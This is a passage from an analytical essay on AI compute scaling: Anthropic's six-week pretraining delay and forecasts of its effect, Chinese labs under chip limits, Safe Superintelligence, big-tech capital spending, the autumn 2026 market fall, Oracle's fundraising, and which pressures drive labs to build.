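The delay was also only one of several measures. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, which postponed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from training and inference teams to safety and security, and was now moving more than 100 others. These included several of its most senior capabilities leads, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

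Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that initially sets this wait at 60 to 90 days.

In its February policy, Anthropic had promised to delay only if it was ahead and the risk was significant. By November it believed, or could reasonably have believed, that both conditions were met. Fable 5.2 had just taken the record on Epoch AI's index, and Amodei had written in September about how serious the danger was. So Anthropic delayed alone nine months after giving up its promise to pause alone, at a time when a delay would hurt it least.

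### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the delay's effect. The group compared when dangerous capabilities would arrive with and without the delay, under a wide range of assumptions. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median postponement of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

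A simpler calculation, which is not the group's own, shows how the number can be so small. Suppose that the next model makes Anthropic's research *s* times as fast as it is now. If the model arrives 42 days late, the lab spends those 42 days working at the old speed. Once it has the model, it is behind by

42 × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

| How much the next model speeds up research | Final delay |
|---|---|
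| 6% | 2.4 days |
| 25% | 8.4 days |
| 50% | 14 days |
| 100% | 21 days |

On this simple account, an estimate of two to three days implies that one new pretrained model speeds up research by about 5–8%. That is plausible if most progress comes from better methods and reinforcement learning, which continue during the delay. But if the dangerous capability can come only from that pretraining run, the delay is the full six weeks.

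Lifland's estimate also seems to conflict with Amodei's footnote, probably because they were measuring different things. Amodei was writing about the schedule of Anthropic's next model, and Lifland about when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland's final delay of two to three days means that Anthropic recovers about 95% of the six weeks, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase "far from all".

The AI Futures Project expects waiting periods to have a larger effect, because they apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait while AI research sped up, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and that of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027, applied to every small improvement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to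 five months. These figures are all medians of very uncertain forecasts.

### A costly signal, or too little to matter?

A signal is convincing if a company that was only pretending would lose too much by sending it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead.

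The true cost was probably lower, because Anthropic had been short of compute for months and could use the idle chips for customers or experiments, though it still owed its suppliers for the capacity. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking may have caused the rise, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders demand the fastest possible training.

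In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. This is plausible, since Anthropic had an unreleased model in November with a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that after such a public statement, someone inside would blow the whistle on a fake pause. Anthropic has also started to work with embedded evaluators, who could in principle check whether the pause is real.

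RogerDearnaley argued in the same thread that the staff moves had downsides too, and that it is rational for Anthropic to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops and the rival doesn't, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points. The argument depends on Anthropic being that much safer, which its critics dispute. It also doesn't rule out a delay short enough for Anthropic to keep its lead.

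Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's example does as much good as Amodei thinks. By staying in front, Anthropic pulls other labs towards better safety practices but also towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so the trade looks poor to him.

Lifland wants a much greater slowdown than Amodei does. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is far too short to allow this without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement, whereas Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland would also rather cap the compute labs may use for AI research than block a model until its developer shows it is safe.

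These positions can both be right. The delay may be too small to make anyone much safer and still be useful evidence that a newly listed company with hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts can postpone its next big training run without being forced to by an accident. It doesn't show that a lab would accept a long delay, or that rivals would follow. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

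Anthropic also didn't reduce how much compute it planned to buy. Its official total of commitments grew slightly in November, when it was supposed to start pretraining. Both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down what they did with their chips, but neither announced that it would order fewer.

### DeepSeek under chip limits

A lab that could afford the largest systems and chose not to build them would be a harder test, but no frontier lab is known to have done this. The nearest cases are companies that got good results with less compute, the most famous being the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

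DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That required about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

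DeepSeek developed much of this efficiency because it couldn't buy better chips. Its engineers rewrote low-level code to get around the slow connections, which would have been less worthwhile with better hardware. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that its problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

DeepSeek's history also shows no preference for small models. V3 used about four times as much training compute as the company's first large model, released about a year earlier. The V3.2 technical report, published in December 2025, said the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because DeepSeek had trained it with less compute, and that the company planned to close the gap by scaling up pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V4, released in April 2026, with roughly three times the compute of V3. V4 still used only about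 a hundredth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

Other Chinese companies did the same. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, promised in early 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of its compute, while American labs could devote far more to research. After the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its better H200 chips to China, Chinese technology companies reportedly ordered more than two million of them for 2026. The US and Chinese governments then put conditions on the sales.

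These companies lacked the compute to scale as far as American labs, and they tried to buy more as soon as they could. Their results show how close to the frontier a lab can stay with far less compute, but they are poor evidence that a lab with a choice would prefer to use less.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, by contrast, had a choice. He had made the original argument for scale as OpenAI's chief scientist, and when he founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he could have raised money by promising to scale again. Instead, he said that everyone talked about the scaling hypothesis but neglected to ask what they were scaling.

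In a podcast interview in November 2025, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Companies liked pretraining in the second period, he said, because it was a low-risk way to turn money into better models. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, and thought the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He argued that a lab needs some compute to prove an idea, but not the most compute anyone has. The first transformers, for example, had needed a few dozen chips at most.

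Safe Superintelligence still bought compute when it could. In 2025 it took money from Alphabet and Nvidia, among others, and agreed to use Google's AI chips. When co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta that summer, Sutskever told staff and investors that the company had the compute and the team it needed. He rejected a particular use of scale and the contest to own the most chips, but he never proposed working without a large cluster.

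Sutskever also argued that his disadvantage was smaller than it looked, because other labs used much of their compute to serve customers and divided the rest among many projects. He is partly right, but the gap is still wide. If Safe Superintelligence spent half of its $3 billion on compute over three years, that would be $500 million a year. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025 was about $9 billion, eighteen times as much.

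Outsiders couldn't judge whether his approach worked because there was no released model to test. His investors had accepted that from the start, since he had told them that the first product would be a safe superintelligence. Few founders could raise $3 billion on those terms, and a lab with customers to keep would find it much harder to wait for an idea.

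## Which pressures weigh most?

Scientific belief, investors, rivals and contracts would all lead labs to build more in good years, so we can't tell from growth alone which pressure weighs most. Their effects should differ when one of the reasons for building weakens.

| If this pressure leads | Expected pattern | What happened up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that scale pays | Spending follows evidence of returns | Mostly fits. Spending plans rose along with cloud sales, and OpenAI shrank a pretraining run when other training worked better. But it has announced no cut in its computing plans since its revenue stopped growing. |
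| Investors | Labs with their own profits, or with founders nobody can outvote, scale less | Mostly fails. Google's lab has about as much compute as OpenAI, and shareholders have begun to reward restraint. |
| Competition | Plans follow rivals' moves, down as well as up | Half fits. Labs quickly copied OpenAI's reasoning models, but they didn't spend less after DeepSeek's cheap model, and none is known to have matched Anthropic's six-week delay. |
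| Contracts or habit | Spending continues after returns or funding weaken | Fits so far, but funding has been tighter for only about two months. |

Some observations fit more than one explanation. A lab that keeps spending through a bad quarter may be locked into contracts, or its leaders may expect returns in 2030. Comparing companies with different funding sources helps a little to tell these explanations apart, as does watching what companies do when funding becomes harder to get.

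### Six companies with different sources of money

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the large technology companies' own forecasts of capital spending (money for buildings and equipment). Epoch AI estimated how much computing power the main American developers had at the end of 2025. The table combines these forecasts and estimates with figures for Alibaba and for the labs that rent most of their computing power.

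| Developer | Who controls it | Main sources of money | Spending in 2026 | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Alphabet, a listed company | Profits, largely from advertising | $195–205 billion of capital spending | 4–5 million, slightly under half of it for Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through special shares | Profits from advertising | $135–145 billion of capital spending | 2.3 million, perhaps half of it for the frontier lab |
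| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | Investors and customers | About $50 billion on compute | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Its co-founders and a trust | Customers and investors | Nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter | At least 1 million |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs | Its parent company | No total available; Colossus 2 had cost about $36 billion by August | 0.6–0.7 million |
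| Alibaba | A listed Chinese company | Profits from online shopping and cloud computing | About $18 billion a year, the average of a three-year pledge | No reliable estimate |

The spending column mixes purchases with rent. Google told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If Google split a $200 billion budget the same way and the buildings lasted 20 years, it would use up about $25 billion worth of what it bought each year. OpenAI's $50 billion pays for one year's use of other companies' machines.

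The compute column is a fairer comparison. Google DeepMind probably had around two million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI, and Meta's lab had about as much compute as Anthropic. A lab can reach this scale without outside funding or shareholders who can outvote its founders.

Investors affect how far a lab's spending can exceed its income. OpenAI's $50 billion of spending is about 1.4 times the $36 billion of revenue it forecast for the year. Anthropic spent about 60 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. OpenAI couldn't have kept spending at its rate for long without outside funding.

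Google and Meta are also becoming more dependent on outside money. Fitzgerald finds that Google, Meta and Amazon each spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter. Google's shortfall was $9.1 billion, though a European fine and a large purchase of inventory added to it. Meta will own only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease them from 2028 and 2029. If this continues, we will soon learn less from comparing self-funded labs with the rest.

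SpaceX's decision to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic is evidence against the theory that labs hoard chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. Habit doesn't explain the deal, and rivalry alone probably doesn't either, because SpaceX gave a competitor a large amount of computing power that it could have kept using itself. SpaceX seems to have compared the rent with what its own researchers could do with the chips. It didn't give up on scale, since it kept expanding Colossus 2.

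Alibaba's average spending is less than a tenth of Google's budget for 2026, but export controls have limited the chips Alibaba can buy, so the gap is weak evidence of what the company wants.

Six companies are too few for a statistical test, and they aren't independent cases. They hire from the same small group of researchers, buy chips that improve on the same schedule, and saw the same jump in demand after ChatGPT. Any of these could have made all six scale up at once. The table also leaves out any company that refused to scale, because it would no longer be at the frontier. The comparison can show that a particular pressure, such as having outside investors, isn't necessary for scaling, but it can't measure how much that pressure adds where it exists.

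### The market fall of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell sharply. On 30 October it lost more than 3.5% as investors worried about the cost of AI, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes a worse day on 5 November, when Nvidia fell 9% and the chipmaker AMD fell 15%. Another drop followed on 4 December after news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled.

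Doubts about the returns on AI were only one cause of the fall. Reuters also mentions higher interest rates and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which made investors fear limits on new data centres. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the American data-centre capacity due to open in 2028. Such limits would make scaling harder without making it less worthwhile, so the fall isn't a clean test of how labs respond to bad news about returns.

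The four biggest builders had updated their forecasts for 2026 at the end of October, when the fall had only just begun.

| Company | October forecast for 2026 | Change since January | Change since July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Up $20 billion | None |
| Google | $195–205 billion | Up $20 billion | None |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Up $20 billion at the low end, $10 billion at the high end | Up $5 billion at the low end |
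| Microsoft | $170 billion | Up by as much as $30 billion, from an estimate of at least $140 billion | Down $5 billion |

Fitzgerald attributes Microsoft's $5 billion cut to other companies delivering capacity late. Amazon and Google both expected to spend considerably more in 2027. None of these companies is known to have lowered its forecast since, but they would normally wait until their next results, in late January or early February, to do so. So it is too early to conclude that they ignored the fall.

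The companies had some evidence of returns when they made these plans. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses, and Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. This is consistent with the companies repeatedly choosing to spend more, although executives who want to spend more have an incentive to give optimistic forecasts.

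The companies had also already committed to heavy future spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not begun. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news summary, puts the total at nearly eight times that of a year earlier. The total equals more than five years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. The commitments also cover energy and inventory, and Alphabet may be able to cancel some of them, but even a company that funds its own spending could now find it hard to stop quickly.

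Shareholders' priorities had already begun to change. On 14 September, in the same month that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slower pace, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that investors were starting to favour companies that could profit by cutting their AI spending. 卓 and 陈 (2026), in *钱”途未卜*, describe the same change over a longer period. Investors had sometimes treated heavy spending as a sign of confidence in a new technology, but now they wanted to know when it would produce returns. If shareholder pressure had been driving the build-out, plans for 2027 should have started to shrink, but by late October they had not.

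### OpenAI and Anthropic in the same market

OpenAI had the clearest bad news. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and roughly 20% below plan. In September, the company set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that it lowered the target to $20 billion after weak demand and was still struggling to reach it.

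Meanwhile, Anthropic raised $81 billion from the public. So investors were still funding frontier AI, but had become choosier about which labs they backed. One investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". Rivalry and investor pressure are hard to separate, because a lab that loses customers to a competitor can also lose the money it would have used to catch up.

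OpenAI could still afford to keep spending. It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion. That would last almost three years at the same rate, though its contracts will probably cost more each year. With such reserves, OpenAI doesn't have to decide within two months whether weak sales are a temporary problem with one model or a reason to build less, so its continued spending is weak evidence of momentum for now. The evidence will be much stronger if sales stay flat for another year and OpenAI signs new contracts of the same size.

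Its smaller suppliers have less time. CoreWeave and another AI cloud company, Nebius, each lost at least half its market value between 6 October and 5 November. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record. If companies like these can't borrow, the labs that rent from them may get less compute than they ordered.

### Oracle's $20 billion

Oracle had promised OpenAI about $300 billion of computing and had to find the money to build it. On 28 October it told investors that its capital spending would peak in the two financial years ending in May 2028. It also promised to raise at most another $20 billion from the markets before mid-2030, apart from refinancing old debt. 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Oracle's shares rose 10.7% that day, after falling about a third earlier in the year.

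Oracle raised the $20 billion on 2 November, on terms reported in EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). Half came from new shares sold at $116, 11.2% below the last closing price before the announcement. At that closing price, Oracle could have raised the same $10 billion with almost 10 million fewer shares. The other half came from bonds paying between 7% and 8.65%, which will cost Oracle about $777 million a year in interest.

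The sale was part of a larger plan that *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026) had reported in June, so it wasn't a response to the market fall. Oracle raised the first $20 billion over the summer, and the November sale completed the plan. That sale was due to close on 4 November, the day before the worst of the fall, so we can't tell from it whether Oracle could have raised the money afterwards.

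Reuters' *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026) notes that the official purpose of the fundraising was general corporate spending, which can include paying off debt or buying back shares. Oracle connected the money to OpenAI on 20 November, when it announced that it had all the funding it needed for the contract. Dina points out that Oracle announced this a minute after the American markets closed and dismissed in advance any reports to the contrary. Not all of this funding comes from investors. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) explains that Oracle also relies on credit from its suppliers, advance payments from customers and hardware that customers bring themselves.

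Oracle's raise is the best example of a contract keeping the build-out going when raising money was expensive. Oracle paid what the market asked so it could meet its commitment. But it also had good reason to go ahead, because its cloud infrastructure revenue had more than doubled in a year. The two explanations lead to different expectations after 2028. If Oracle keeps its promise to limit fundraising, it can finish what it has signed for, but a much larger project would require a new decision and funding from Oracle's own profits or someone else's money.

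Investors set a limit on spending. They rewarded Oracle for saying its spending would peak, and its shares slipped when it asked for more cash.

### Large clusters, replaceable methods

Contracts commit a lab to chips, power and buildings but not to a particular way of training a model, and labs have changed their methods several times while their compute kept growing. Committing to compute while staying flexible about methods is arguably sensible. New methods spread quickly and large clusters take years to build, so a lab that already has a cluster can use almost anyone's discovery.

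Suppose a start-up has a fiftieth of a leading lab's compute and discovers a method that makes compute 100 times more effective. It can now train a model as if it had twice the leader's compute. If the method were only ten times better, the start-up would still be behind. Once the leader copies the method, it is 50 times ahead again. Copying a method can take less time than adding compute. Other labs needed only about six months to release their own reasoning models after OpenAI's, while a one-gigawatt site takes about two years and $38 billion to build.

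DeepSeek's success didn't persuade richer labs to build less, partly because a cheap method that also works at a large scale makes a big cluster more valuable. For the same reason, a lab can be confident about buying chips while unsure which method will win, and may still have reason to buy them if its favourite technique fails.

The argument assumes that the new method keeps improving with more compute, that rivals can copy it, and that it runs well on the chips the lab already owns. Copying may be difficult because labs now guard their results closely, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A design that needed very different hardware would make the existing clusters a burden, and Sara Hooker's work on the "hardware lottery" suggests that researchers might be slow to notice such a design.

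The argument is also worrying because it turns even cheap breakthroughs into reasons to buy compute. Leaders who rely on it might describe each purchase as a new decision when nothing could have changed it. Evidence against the argument would require both a method that gives a small lab nearly everything a large one gets and a large lab that responds by ordering fewer chips.

### Why the blame doesn't divide into shares

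The pressures reinforce one another. Researchers' confidence in scale attracts investors, whose money lets a lab sign long contracts for computing capacity. With those contracts signed, a supplier such as Oracle borrows money to build the capacity, and the lab then needs more revenue to pay for it. To earn that revenue, the lab has to match its rivals' models, and its rivals are under the same pressure to match the lab's. When the extra compute produces a better model, the result seems to confirm the researchers' confidence in scale.

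The process can also reverse. When news of OpenAI's flat revenue came out on 4 December, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's 8%. Falls like these make it more expensive for suppliers to raise money and build. 卓 and 陈 report a warning from the investor Steve Eisman that if OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't meet its commitments, the damage could spread through the whole AI supply chain.

Nobody can say that belief in scale causes, for example, 40% of the spending, because the effect of that belief depends on how much money a lab can raise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab would spend $10 billion a year if its leaders had no special belief in scale and it had little outside money. With the belief alone, it would spend $15 billion, because it couldn't afford more. With the money alone, it would spend $12 billion, because its leaders would see no reason to spend more. With both, it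 would spend $50 billion.

The lab spends $40 billion more than it would with neither the belief nor the money. If the belief came first, it added $5 billion, or 12.5% of the increase. If the money came first, the belief added $38 billion, or 95%. An average of the two wouldn't describe anything that happened. Taking away the belief would cut spending by $38 billion, and taking away the money would cut it by $35 billion. These two amounts add up to $73 billion, far more than the $40 billion increase.

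Expected returns are the most important pressure, because most of the others would lose their force without the belief that more compute will be profitable. Investors would have no reason to fund larger systems, a rival's new data centre would be no threat, and a signed contract would only be an obligation to make payments. However, much of the evidence for this pressure comes from executives who were seeking funding at the time.

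Competition is probably the next strongest pressure. It does more to explain why labs scale up so fast than why they scale up at all, since chips keep getting cheaper and a lab without rivals could wait for prices to fall. However, nobody has seen the leading labs operate without rivals, so the size of the effect is a guess.

Outside money matters much more to some labs than to others. Without it, OpenAI would have to cut its compute spending by more than a quarter just to match its revenue, before paying any staff, while Google could keep most of its programme. Contracts determine much of the computing capacity that opens over the next one to three years and less of what opens after that, but they would quickly matter more if demand fell.

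Habit and professional identity have the least evidence behind them. OpenAI changed how it trained its models when a better method appeared, and SpaceX rented out a data centre it could have kept for itself. Habit may still affect which alternatives researchers think of, but spending figures can't show this because ideas nobody proposed never received a budget.
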